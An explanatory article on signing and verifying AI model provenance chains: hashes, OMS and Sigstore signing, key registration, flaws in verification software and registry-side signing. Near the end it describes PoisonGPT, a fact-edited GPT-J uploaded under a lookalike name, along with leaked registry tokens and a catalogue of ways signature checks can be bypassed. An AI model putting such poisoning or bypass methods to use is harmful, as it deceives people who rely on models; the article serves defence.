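# Failure points in signed provenance chains for AI models and training records

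## What is a signed provenance chain for an AI model?

A signed provenance chain for an AI model is a series of cryptographically signed statements that record where the model came from, who changed it and where it now runs. A full chain covers, in order, the training data, the trained weights (the numbers that make up the model), the registry that distributes the weights, and the machine that answers a user's request. Each statement identifies a file by its fingerprint and is signed by whoever made the statement. Anyone who relies on the model can check the signatures before using it.

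Signed provenance chains are needed because most people run models that somebody else made. Registries such as Hugging Face and Kaggle let a publisher upload a model with a "model card", a page describing its purpose, training and limits. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing prevents the publisher from lying on that page. Inspecting the weights is not enough either. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the links between cryptography and AI, there is no generally effective method for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted during training.

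### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash, which serves as a fingerprint of the file. Under SHA-256, a common choice, the hash is 64 characters long whether the input is one word or a model of several hundred gigabytes. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification for signatures, requires that nobody can feasibly construct a file to fit a given hash, or find two different files with the same hash. A hash can therefore stand in for the file, but it doesn't show who made the file.

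To sign a file, a signer needs a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. A signing algorithm takes the file's hash and the private key and produces a digital signature, which anyone with the public key can check against the file. If a developer signs a model file and somebody later changes a single weight, the changed file has a different hash and the check fails.

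So far the check ties the file to a key but doesn't establish who owns that key. NIST gives the example that anybody can generate a key pair, sign a message with it and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. The signature would still pass the mathematical check. NIST therefore separates verification, which is the calculation alone, from validation, which also requires assurance about who owns the key.

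The usual way to get that assurance is a certificate, a small signed file that binds a public key to a name, for instance "this key belongs to the owner of northfield.example". A certificate authority, an organisation that checks such ownership, signs the file. Anyone who accepts the certificate still has to trust the authority.

A signature placed directly on a file carries very little meaning, and the signer and reader must agree beforehand on what it means, such as "we made this" or "this is fit for use". SLSA's *Software attestations*, documentation from a project on software supply-chain security, describes an alternative called an attestation, in which the signer writes the meaning out. An attestation has a subject (the file, identified by its hash), a predicate (what the signer states about it) and a signature over both. For example, a tester could sign the statement "The model with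 hash b52… scored 71 on this benchmark".

An attestation can also list other files by hash, such as the inputs to a process. This is how statements link up into a chain: the hash that one party gives for its output turns up again as an input in the next party's statement. (Hardware attestation is a separate thing, in which a key inside a chip signs a statement about the code running on it.)

### A worked example

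Suppose a developer, Northfield, trains a model, Heron, partly on text from a data supplier, Textbank. Northfield is the producer. A registry stores Heron and distributes it. Smallweights, which has no connection to Northfield, downloads Heron and quantizes it, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on smaller machines. A host, Quayside, runs the quantized version and sells access. A hospital buys access and wants to know that the answers come from Heron, so the hospital is the verifier.

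One organisation can hold several of these roles. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, notes in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that whoever receives a model and passes on an altered one is both a consumer and a producer. Smallweights should therefore sign its work, just as Northfield does.

A complete chain for Heron would contain these statements, each with its maker's signature:

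1. Textbank, on delivery: "Our dataset has the hash 7a1…." Usually missing today.
2. Northfield, at the end of training: "We ran code 3e9… with these settings on dataset 7a1… and other listed data, and got weights with the hash b52…." Usually missing today.
3. Northfield, on publication: "Heron 1.0 consists of these files, with these hashes, including weights b52…." Sometimes present.
4. The registry: "Northfield uploaded these files, its signature verified, and we distribute them unchanged." Useful but optional.
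5. Smallweights: "We made file c08… from weights b52…, with this recipe, this calibration data and this software build." Usually missing today.
6. Quayside: "File c08… produced the answer with the hash f4d…." Usually missing today.

The training statement is the longest. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that it cover the datasets and how the developer sampled from them, the training scripts, the software environment, the main settings including random seeds, the type of chip, and the run's timing, logs and output hashes. The paper also proposes a separate release statement about safe use, covering details such as the file format, any code inside the package, scan results and the permissions the model needs. Developers rarely tie either kind of claim cryptographically to the files it describes, which Tan and colleagues consider a core gap.

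Some projects keep the records underlying a provenance chain. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of further training on the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a record for each of five stages, from training through deployment to evaluation. One copy is stored with the files and another in a central registry, so the history survives if the registry goes down. Such records become links in a provenance chain once somebody signs them. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs the training itself, hashes the datasets, the model and the test metrics, and signs the result. Users cannot run arbitrary code during training, because that would let them falsify the record. The platform is a proof of concept, offered as a reference architecture.

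Northfield should sign twice because, according to CoSAI, an insider could swap the weights between the end of training and publication. Insiders can also do harm earlier. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite press reports from October 2024 that ByteDance had fired an intern for interfering with a training run. In a case like that, a signature made at the end of training would have covered a model that was already damaged.

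The publication statement is the one that has seen real use. According to CoSAI, since March 2025 NVIDIA has signed all of its own models that it publishes in its NGC registry. Research cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that publishers have used Hugging Face's older signing option for fewer than 2% of models. Signing a model's files as they stand is only the first of CoSAI's three maturity levels. The second chains signatures from a model to the things it depends on, and the third adds detailed attestations that automated policies can act on.

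CoSAI wants registries to check signatures on upload, but adds that this benefits users little, because they should check the signatures anyway.

The chain usually breaks after publication. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. None of the 198 that held a model file recorded the build environment, which an outsider would need to repeat the quantization from the record and compare hashes. Smallweights would not solve this problem by signing only its own file, since a dishonest quantizer can sign a doctored file just as easily. The signed statement has to name the inputs so that someone else can repeat the quantization.

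The host's statement is even rarer, and the host's ordinary logs are a poor substitute. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls server logs "self-certifying" because the organisation that writes them also controls the system that could alter them. It proposes that a security chip in the machine running the model sign a certificate containing the hash of the response. An auditor could then check that hash against the text a user received.

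The hospital has to trace the answer back to Quayside's file, then to Heron's weights, and then to the training data. Without a signature from Quayside or Smallweights, it cannot verify even the first of these links. Northfield's signature may be valid, but it covers a file the hospital never handles.

### What a signed claim amounts to

CoSAI sorts signed claims about models into three kinds. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim states that a certain process, with certain inputs, produced the model. A general property claim states that the model has some property, such as a particular benchmark score. Northfield's publication statement is an integrity claim, and its training statement is a provenance claim.

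All of them end with "as attested by identity A", so a valid signature establishes that A made the claim, but not that the claim is true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* similarly notes that the hashes a company publishes on a blockchain identify the model but are not, on their own, a reason to trust it. CoSAI also concedes that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

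Some kinds of claim are much easier to check than others. Anyone with the file can recompute a hash, and anyone with the model and the test set can rerun a benchmark. An outsider would need the data and probably the means to repeat the run to check a claim about training, and few outsiders have either.

CoSAI uses what it calls the claimant model, in which the verifier first decides whether to trust identity A, then checks that the signature is A's, and only then accepts the content. If A turns out to have made a false claim, the verifier trusts A less in future.

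The idea comes from Google's work on public logs, and the original includes a role that the short version leaves out. In Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation for an open-source logging system, a claimant makes a claim and a "believer" acts on it. A third party can find out whether the claim is true, and reports false claims to an arbiter. Confusingly, the document calls this third party the verifier. The hospital would be the believer, even though it checks signatures, because it then relies on them.

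Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model* describes a phone maker, PhoneCo, that signs a software update. PhoneCo's single signature covers several claims: that the update has a certain hash, that it is the only one with its version number, and that it works and contains no known attack. People can't check all of these claims equally well. PhoneCo's security team can check the hash and the version number, while an outside security company checks for malicious code.

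This is the scheme's weakest point for Heron. Trillian's document allows a believer to "trust but verify", which means acting now and expecting somebody to check later. The hospital can accept Northfield's training statement on those terms, but it is hard to say who would check it. Textbank might confirm its own delivery, but it could not rule out that Northfield also used other data and left it off the list. The hospital can withdraw its trust in Northfield over a false statement only if someone discovers that the statement is false.

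Signing protects against a malicious registry altering a model only if the verifier checks the signature and already knows whose it should be. CoSAI's statement that signing completely eliminates this risk is therefore too strong. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite attacks on Hugging Face in which the attackers made their models look like the work of reputable organisations. Such an attacker can also produce a valid signature under the lookalike name.

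### Two breaches behind the current tools

The public logs that model signing now uses go back to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* reports that on August 28 someone used a fraudulent certificate for google.com to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. DigiNotar had known of the breach since at least July 19. Investigators counted at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the true number may never be known because DigiNotar had no complete record of the certificates its systems had issued. The company was bankrupt by September 20. When browsers and other software stopped trusting its certificates, Dutch government services that relied on them also failed, and for a time people in the Netherlands could not buy or sell cars.

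Those certificates passed every cryptographic check, and Google had no way to see that somebody had issued a certificate in its name. Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public append-only logs that the owner of a web address can search for certificates it never requested. Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* dates the first log to March 2013, and Chrome began requiring logging for new certificates in 2018. A log gives the victim a chance to notice a bad certificate but does not prevent one from being issued.

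In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service inserted a malicious component into the company's network-management software before release. The component was then signed with SolarWinds' legitimate certificate, according to *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private* (2020), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Unlike in the DigiNotar case, the name on the certificate was correct, but the signed file was malicious.

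Sigstore is a free service that lets developers sign with an account they already have and enters each signature in a public log. The SolarWinds attack brought attention to Sigstore, but the dates suggest that work on it was already under way. Meiklejohn and colleagues credit the attack with Sigstore's creation, yet Sigstore's *Research* page puts the start of the log in mid-2020, months before the attack became public that December. In an article reposted by Purdue University, one of the founders recalls proposing the idea around 2019. It is also unclear whether Sigstore would have stopped the attack, since a log entry for the malicious file would have looked like the entry for any other SolarWinds release.

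### How each link can fail

Any link in Heron's chain can fail while every signature on it still verifies.

| Link | A way it can fail |
|---|---|
| Key registration | A certificate ties the signing key to an impostor or a lookalike name |
| Delegated signing | Northfield's automated pipeline signs a file that an attacker slipped into it |
| Registry | The registry hands out an outdated version with a genuine signature |
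| Transparency log | A fraudulent signature sits in the log and nobody looks |
| Training record | Northfield signs a false or incomplete list of its data |
| Altered copy | Smallweights signs a file that does not derive from Heron's weights |
| Host | Quayside runs a different model from the one it names |
| Verifier | The hospital checks that a signature is valid but not whose it is |

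## How are model weights signed and checked?

Northfield's publication statement is the only one of the six statements in Heron's chain that has an established format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes that format, which comes from the Open Source Security Foundation. A published model is usually a folder that contains configuration files, a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces the model can process) and the weights, which are often split over several files. OMS puts a single signature over the whole folder.

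### From a folder to a signature

To sign Heron, Northfield runs a program that does four things:

1. It hashes every file in the folder.
2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash, for example config.json with 91c… and weights.bin with b52….
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest and the signature in a small separate file, model.sig by default, which Northfield publishes beside the model.

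The files need a fixed order, or two people could hash the same folder and get different results. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who wrote a software library for signing models, sort the files alphabetically by full path.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes three layers in the signature file. The innermost layer is the manifest, written as an in-toto statement, which is a standard format for attestations. The next layer is an envelope that holds the statement and the signature. The outer layer, the Sigstore bundle, adds what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. Signing does not change the model's own files.

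Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of a program that implements the format, describes verification in two steps. The program first checks the signature on the manifest, then hashes the files on the verifier's disk and compares the results with the manifest. The hospital needs both steps because the first shows only that the manifest came from the signer, and the second shows only that the files match the manifest.

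Red Hat demonstrates this on Granite 3.2 2B, a small IBM model. It signs the model folder, verifies it successfully, then deletes config.json and verifies again. The program reports "Signature mismatch". The message is slightly misleading, because the mismatch is in the list of files. The signature on the manifest is still good, and the weights haven't changed.

Signing the manifest prevents a problem with the older practice of signing each file separately, where somebody could combine the weights from one Heron release with the tokenizer from another and every signature would still verify. Another older practice is to pack everything into one file and sign that, but then a user who needs only one component has to download and hash the whole package. A manifest holds a hash for each file, so in principle a user could check a single component, although the default check expects the complete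 folder, as the deleted configuration file shows.

### Three ways to sign

OMS leaves Northfield free to choose how it signs the manifest.

The simplest way to sign the weights is with a bare key pair. Northfield keeps the private key and gives the hospital the public key, which the hospital must receive through a channel it already trusts. Anyone who steals the private key can sign as Northfield until the hospital learns of the theft. Northfield can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the private key in a hardware device, which the signing program supports.

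With a certificate chain, a certificate authority vouches for Northfield's key. That authority may have its own certificate from a higher authority, and so on up to a root certificate that the hospital already holds. One root can cover many signers, so the hospital doesn't have to collect a key from each. But the verification command that Maruseac and colleagues show for certificate chains takes a root certificate and no expected signer. If the root serves thousands of companies, the check could accept a signature from any of them. The check makes more sense with a root that issues certificates only to signers the hospital would accept.

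The third way is keyless signing through Sigstore. The name is a little confusing, because there is still a key, but it exists only briefly. Meiklejohn and colleagues give the procedure:

1. Northfield's engineer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and gets an identity token, a short-lived credential showing which account is logged in.
2. The signing program creates a throwaway key pair and signs the account's name with the private key, to prove that it has that key.
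3. The program sends the token, the public key and this proof to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio returns a certificate that binds the key to the account, typically for ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest and submits the signature, the certificate and the signed metadata to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor returns a proof that the log contains the entry.
5. The program puts the certificate and the proof into the bundle. Northfield has no further use for the private key.

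Sigstore doesn't need a system for cancelling certificates because they last only ten minutes. Nearly all of them have expired by the time anybody uses them to verify a signature, so the verifier checks whether the signing took place within those ten minutes. This check depends on a trustworthy record of the time, and several of the software flaws described below concern that record.

| | Bare key pair | Certificate chain | Keyless signing |
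|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer must protect | A long-lived private key | A long-lived private key | A login account |
| What the verifier needs beforehand | The signer's public key | A root certificate | The expected account and identity provider, plus Sigstore's own public keys |
| Public record of the signing | None by default | None by default | An entry in Rekor |

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends keyless signing as the default for every machine-learning pipeline. The signing account may belong to an automated process instead of a person. For a GitHub Actions job, for example, the identity is the address of the workflow file. Companies can also run private copies of Fulcio and Rekor.

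Verifiers have to supply the account they expect to have signed the model. IBM's *Signature verification*, a set of instructions for its signed Granite models, gives Granite.Preview@ibm.com as the expected account. Checking a signature against that address shows which account signed, but not which organisation controls the account.

### What the signature covers

The signature covers only the files in the manifest, so it matters which files the signer left out. Sigstore's program skips the version-control system Git's own files, and signers can exclude other paths. According to Sigstore's release notes, *Releases*, the signature has recorded which files were ignored since version 1.1.0, and the verifying program can skip the same ones automatically.

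That saves the hospital from guessing which files to exclude. It also means anyone can change an excluded file without the check failing. This hardly matters for a Git settings file. But if Northfield had excluded a script that runs when the model loads, an attacker could rewrite that script and the check would still pass. A verifier should therefore look at the list of exclusions before accepting a successful result.

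A file added after signing normally makes the check fail, because it is on the disk but not in the manifest, and IBM tells users to make sure they haven't added, removed or modified anything. Version 1.1.0 introduced an option, --ignore_unsigned_files, that lets the check pass despite extra files. With the option on, the hospital learns that all of Northfield's files are intact, but the folder may also hold files that Northfield never saw. Whether those files can do harm depends on whether the software that loads the model opens them.

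Leaving some files out of the signature is useful because a tester might want to add a signed benchmark result to Heron's folder a month after release without invalidating Northfield's signature. A change proposed on GitHub (2025) would exclude signature and attestation files by default, so that attestations can accumulate over a model's life. Each attestation would then need its own signature.

The OMS check is weaker on the model's name and version. CoSAI words an integrity claim as "model X has been generated with this digest" (hash). The check confirms the digest but doesn't establish that the files are the X the verifier asked for. Maruseac and colleagues list the model version among the details that the format might include in future. According to the release notes, the program handles a model name during signing and verification, but Sigstore's documented verification commands include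 no expected name or version to compare.

Suppose Northfield signed Heron 0.9, found a serious fault in it, and then signed Heron 1.0 from the same account. An attacker who controls a download page could label the 0.9 files "Heron 1.0" and offer them with their genuine signature file. The hospital's check would succeed, since the files match the manifest and the account is Northfield's. An attacker could also substitute a small model for a large one, or an internal experiment for a finished product, if Northfield had signed both.

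A successful check shows that Northfield signed the files, but not that they are Heron 1.0. To confirm the version, the hospital could compare the hashes with ones that Northfield publishes elsewhere for version 1.0. Northfield could also put the name and version in the signed statement, but that helps only if the hospital's software compares them with what the hospital meant to download. A model card inside the folder also helps if somebody reads it, because the signature covers it like any other file.

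### How long hashing takes

The manifest is short, so signing it is quick and almost all the time goes into hashing the files. SHA-256 processes a file in sequence, with each step using the result of the previous one. Hashing a very large file therefore keeps one processor core busy while the others sit idle.

Meiklejohn and colleagues get round this by splitting a large file into chunks, C1 to Cn, and computing

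H(H(C1) || H(C2) || … || H(Cn))

where H is the hash function and || means joining the results end to end. The default chunk size is 1 GB. A file of 2.5 GB gives three chunks, whose SHA-256 hashes take up 32 bytes each, so the last step hashes only 96 bytes. Several cores can work on different chunks at once. A change anywhere in the file still changes the final hash, as does swapping two different chunks.

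Hashing a file in chunks gives a different result from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same file. A verifier has to use the same chunk size as the signer, and can't compare the result with a plain SHA-256 value on a web page.

The library's authors timed this method on a machine with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. For three of Meta's Llama models the averages over five runs were:

| Repository | Total size | Hashing | Hashing and signing |
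|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.93 GB | 1.05 s | 1.48 s |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 262.86 GB | 167.36 s | 168.26 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,275.95 GB | 1,940.62 s | 1,941.23 s |

The largest repository is 76 times the size of the smallest but took more than 1,800 times as long to hash. The operating system keeps recently read files in memory, and the 8B model fits there, but the machine has to read the other two from disk. The 1.5-second figure therefore applies to a model already in memory. At the disk speeds implied by the two larger models, hashing the 8B model for the first time would take 20 to 25 seconds.

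The half-hour for Llama-3.1-405B covers every file in the repository, but a user may download only one copy of the model. At two bytes per weight, that copy would take up about 810 GB and should take around 12 minutes to hash on the same machine.

Signing added less than a second in each case, mostly for the call to Rekor. Apart from hashing, verification took about 6 milliseconds because it needs no network connection. But the verifier has to hash all the files again, so checking a huge model takes nearly as long as signing it.

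Hashing takes little time compared with the other work of producing a model. A 1 TB test file took 800 seconds to hash and 4,151 seconds to save. Producers can easily accept this delay because they sign a release once, but it matters more to hosts, which may load the same model many times.

### Checking at download, loading later

If Quayside downloads a signed model, verifies it and stores it on a shared disk, anyone with write access to the disk could alter the files before a server restarts and loads them three weeks later. The check at download would not catch the change. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap.

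In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) recommend checking signatures each time the model is used, including on upload to a registry, before deployment, and before somebody builds another model from it. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool for doing these checks in Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Checking a small model is quick, but checking a large one can take many minutes, and a host that restarts servers often may be unwilling to wait that long each time.

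The alternative is to store the result of an earlier check. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, warn that a stored result can become stale if someone modifies the weights later, and that attackers can target the stored results themselves. They also note that checking immediately before loading leaves a gap. The main processor hashes the weights, which then move to the memory of the GPU, the chip that runs the model. An attacker with access to that memory or the connection to it can still change the weights after the check.

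Two papers from October 2025 propose hashing the weights on the GPU instead. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) uses a Merkle tree. The program divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, and thousands of GPU threads hash the blocks in parallel. It then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. This happens after the weights have reached GPU memory, so the check catches tampering on the disk or on the way to the GPU. It doesn't catch later changes to GPU memory, and the design assumes that the user's checking software is sound.

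On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, the fastest version of Sentry ran between 11 and 269 times as fast as ordinary hashing on the main processor. The largest speedup was for GPT2-XL with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, which many processors accelerate with dedicated instructions, the speedup was at most 30-fold on the A6000 and reached 52-fold on an A100, a data-centre GPU. For GPT2-XL, which takes up 8.6 GB, the method needed 54 MB of extra GPU memory.

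These ratios probably overstate what a host would gain over the best existing software. Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry with conventional sequential hashing, which took up to 26 seconds on GPT2-XL. Chunked hashing took about a second on a model more than three times that size, though on a large server with the data already in memory. GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, was also the largest model tested, and it is far smaller than the models for which hashing is a real burden. The stronger argument for Sentry is that it checks the copy that is about to run.

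Sentry also checks training data. Training programs shuffle their data, and an ordinary hash changes with the order. Sentry therefore uses lattice hashing, which hashes each item separately and adds the results, so the total is the same in any order. If the data comes from several suppliers, Sentry keeps a separate total for each and compares it with that supplier's signed total at the end. The whole data-loading process ran up to 27 times as fast as the baseline on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and up to 10 times as fast on HellaSwag, a set of text questions.

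The Intel Labs paper by Spoczynski and Melara gives a looser figure, with the time for a 100 GB model falling from minutes to seconds. That is plausible, since moving the weights alone takes about three seconds at the 32 GB per second they quote for the connection between the main processor and the GPU. They also mention less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which could apply only to weights already in GPU memory. The protection against tampering with the check itself isn't available yet because it relies on a planned Intel feature that extends a protected area of the processor to the GPU.

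A host can't use Sentry to check weights against an existing OMS signature. Sentry hashes the weights in GPU memory, while OMS hashes the files on disk, so the hashes won't match. Northfield would have to publish a signed Sentry hash as well, and Quayside would still need the ordinary check for the configuration files and the tokenizer.

### Flaws in the checking software

A verifier also relies on the checking program to run every check and report the result correctly. Security advisories and release notes published since December 2024 describe several programs that failed to do this.

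The clearest failure was in the model-signing program itself. When a signature check failed, its command-line tool could still print that verification had passed and return a success code. A pipeline that relied on this code would have accepted a tampered model. Sigstore fixed the fault in version 1.0.1, which also restored support for experimental signatures from before 1.0 because some production systems still used them. That support reproduces the old behaviour "bug for bug".

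Sigstore-ruby, a library for the Ruby programming language, had a similar error. SecAlerts' *CVE-2026-31830* (2026) reports that the library compared a file with the hash in its signed attestation but ignored any mismatch, so it reported success whether or not the file matched. Version 0.2.3 fixed the error in March 2026.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) explains that Cosign, a Sigstore tool for signing software packages, could accept a genuine entry from the Rekor log without comparing it with the file, signature or key being checked. An attacker who had already stolen a developer's key or account could attach an unrelated entry, and the developer would find no trace of the forgery in the log. An earlier release had fixed the same problem, but a rewrite of the code brought it back. Under default settings, the flaw affected Cosign 2 but not Cosign 3. *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) from INCIBE,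 Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the repaired versions as 2.6.2 and 3.0.4.

A verifier can require entries in more than one log, in case an attacker controls one of them. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) reports that before version 1.2.0, the Go library sigstore-go counted entries instead of separate logs, so a single compromised log could supply all the required entries.

The recorded time of signing has caused trouble in three libraries:

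- **sigstore-python:** When a bundle contained no signed time, the library accepted an unsigned one. GitLab's *CVE-2024-55655* (2024) gives version 3.6.0 as the fix.
- **sigstore-js:** GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Sigstore/Verify package* (2026) describes a similar error in this JavaScript library, where an attacker who supplied the bundle could choose the time that the library used to judge whether a certificate was valid.
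- **sigstore-go:** The library didn't compare the time of signing with the validity period of a long-lived key, so somebody with an expired key could still produce signatures that it accepted. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026), version 1.2.1 fixed this in July 2026.

The model-signing program depends on the sigstore-python library, which had a flaw in its login process. When a user logs in, the library creates a random value and should check that the same value comes back with the reply. OSV's *CVE-2026-24408* (2026) reports that the library skipped this check until version 4.2.0. An attacker who intercepted the login could have made a user sign under the attacker's account, which GCVE's *GHSA-hm8f-75xx-w2vr* (2026) calls "confusing but not dangerous". A verifier who expected Northfield's account would reject the resulting signature. Version 1.1.1 of model-signing accepts any sigstore-python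 release from 4.0 onwards, so an installation that nobody has updated may still contain the flaw.

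## How does a verifier know whose key signed a model?

Even a faultless checking program can confirm only that a signature matches a public key. The calculation does not use the organisation's name, so an impostor can label a key "Northfield" and sign a doctored copy of Heron with it.

Somebody therefore has to establish, by some means other than cryptography, that a key or an account belongs to a real organisation, a step called key registration. A certificate doesn't remove the need for this step, because the name in a certificate is just data signed with another key. Every chain of certificates ends at a key that the hospital must accept for some reason other than a signature.

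The hospital can't take the key from the signature file either. Red Hat notes that the file contains a copy, but that copy could be an impostor's own key, in which case the impostor's signature would pass the check.

### Four ways to register a key

The registry can keep the list of keys. Under Hugging Face's older signing option, Northfield adds a public key to its account and signs each change to the model's files with the matching private key, using GPG, a program that implements the PGP signing standard. Anyone who takes over the account, or who has access to the list inside the registry, could add a false key. Northfield would notice if it looked through its own keys. The hospital would be unlikely to notice, because it sees only a key attached to the right account and has no public record of when each key was added.

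Signatures help little if people can't match them to the right key. The Python Package Index, the main registry for Python software, once accepted PGP signatures alongside packages. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, few publishers supplied them, and a significant portion of those supplied could not be verified. The index stopped accepting PGP signatures in 2023.

Another option is a self-signed certificate, which OpenSSF lists among the methods that the OMS format accepts. The key holder writes down a name and signs the statement with that same key. Anyone can produce one for "Northfield" in a few seconds, and Northfield would learn of it only by chance. A self-signed certificate therefore gives the hospital no more assurance of who holds the key than a bare key does. It works well enough if a Northfield employee has given the hospital the certificate's hash in person.

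Northfield could also run its own certificate authority and issue certificates to its teams. The hospital then needs only Northfield's root certificate, not one shared with thousands of other companies. But an administrator of the authority, or an intruder with the same access, could issue a certificate for a false key. Only Northfield could notice, by comparing the certificate with its own records, and those records could be incomplete, as DigiNotar's were. A smaller problem is that the verification command takes no signer's name in this mode, so it would accept a certificate for a junior research team as readily as one for the release team. Northfield can avoid this by keeping a separate root for releases.

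With keyless signing, signers don't register a key. Sigstore issues a certificate to whatever account logs in, so the account serves as the signer's identity. *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing* (Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias, 2024) describes three ways to abuse this. The signature still verifies if an attacker steals the signer's login, takes over the identity provider and issues tokens for people who never logged in, or tampers with the signing program so that it signs more than the user intended.

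Northfield is more likely to notice an impostor's signature under this design than under the others, because each signature goes into a public log. It can search the log for entries under its own account that it didn't make. That search won't find an impostor who signs from a different account with a similar name.

Okafor and colleagues propose a system, DiVerify, in which one stolen login isn't enough to impersonate a signer. The verifier can demand evidence from several independent sources, such as an identity provider and a hardware key, plus a statement from an isolated component confirming that nobody had modified the signing program. All the evidence has to come from the same signing session, so an attacker can't combine an old login with a new hardware check. Signing took less than 400 milliseconds in their prototype. But the sources may be less independent than they look. For example,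 two accounts linked to the same email address add little protection against someone who gets into that email.

### When the registry signs for the uploader

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment at Kaggle, which Google owns, that spares publishers the work of signing. The registry signs each model during the upload:

1. The publisher logs in to Kaggle and uploads the model with the usual tools.
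2. Kaggle acts as the identity provider and vouches for the publisher's Kaggle account.
3. Kaggle gets a short-lived certificate from Sigstore for that account, signs the model and stores the signature beside it.
4. The signature goes into Sigstore's log. Kaggle verifies it and displays the model as "signed".

Kaggle's access rules determine which users may sign for an organisation such as Northfield.

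Publishers get a signature this way without learning anything about signing. If someone later alters the files on a mirror or in Kaggle's storage, the signature check fails, unless that person can also use Kaggle's signing system.

This signing scheme doesn't protect against Kaggle itself, or against an intruder who controls Kaggle's login and signing systems. Suppose such an intruder swaps Heron's weights between the upload and the signing. Kaggle hashes the doctored files, vouches for Northfield's account and receives a genuine certificate. The hospital's check succeeds. The log contains one entry, at the time Northfield expected, so Northfield would discover the swap only by hashing its own copy and comparing the result with the log. If the intruder instead replaced the files and signed them again a month later, a second entry would appear, which is easier to spot.

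This limits CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. The claim holds if Northfield signs Heron on its own machines before uploading it, using an account that the registry doesn't control, and the hospital knows which account to expect. If the registry supplies both the identity and the signature, the claim fails.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible but allows signing as late as when the model enters the registry, which is when Kaggle signs. CoSAI also argues that attackers would have to compromise several parties to hide their involvement, such as the system that produces a model and the one that issues signing credentials. In Kaggle's design, Sigstore is still a separate party, but it certifies whichever account Kaggle vouches for.

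OpenSSF lets users check a signature either in a notebook (a page of runnable code) on the registry's site or with the ordinary program on their own machine. Only the local program helps against a dishonest registry, because the registry also controls the notebook.

When someone edits or merges code on GitHub's website, GitHub signs the change with its own key. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) examined 5.9 billion code changes from public software projects and found that this one key had signed changes for 30.4 million authors. About half of all authors had no signing key of their own but appeared on changes that a platform had signed. Only 0.74% had a personal key.

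Automatic signing by registries could raise the number of signed models just as fast, but most new signatures would show only that someone had logged in to a registry account. Kaggle's version is at least more specific than GitHub's, because each certificate contains the uploader's account. Northfield could also sign Heron before the upload and let Kaggle add a second signature as a record of who uploaded it.

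### Signing in somebody else's name

The simplest way to get into an account is to find credentials that its users have exposed. An API token is a string of characters that lets a program act for a user without a password, and developers sometimes leave tokens in code they publish. For *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, Lanyado (2023) searched GitHub and Hugging Face in November 2023 and found 1,681 working tokens. They gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Tokens belonging to 655 users allowed changes as well as reading, and 77 of these covered an organisation's repositories. As a demonstration, Lanyado created a repository called "test" in meta-llama, the account Meta uses to distribute its Llama models.

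Many of the organisations cancelled their tokens on the day they heard. SecurityWeek reports that Hugging Face later abolished organisation-wide tokens and improved its system for finding and cancelling leaked ones. But developers still leak credentials. CIO Influence's *AI Is Fueling Secrets Sprawl* cites figures from the security company GitGuardian showing an 81% rise in leaks of credentials for AI services, though these figures cover much more than model registries.

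The harm a stolen token can do depends on who signs the model. If Northfield signs Heron before uploading it, a thief can replace the files but can't produce Northfield's signature for the new ones. If the registry signs everything that arrives with a valid token, the thief's files get a signature in Northfield's name.

An attacker who can't get into an account can open another one with a similar name. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. They used a method for editing single facts, and the edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h".

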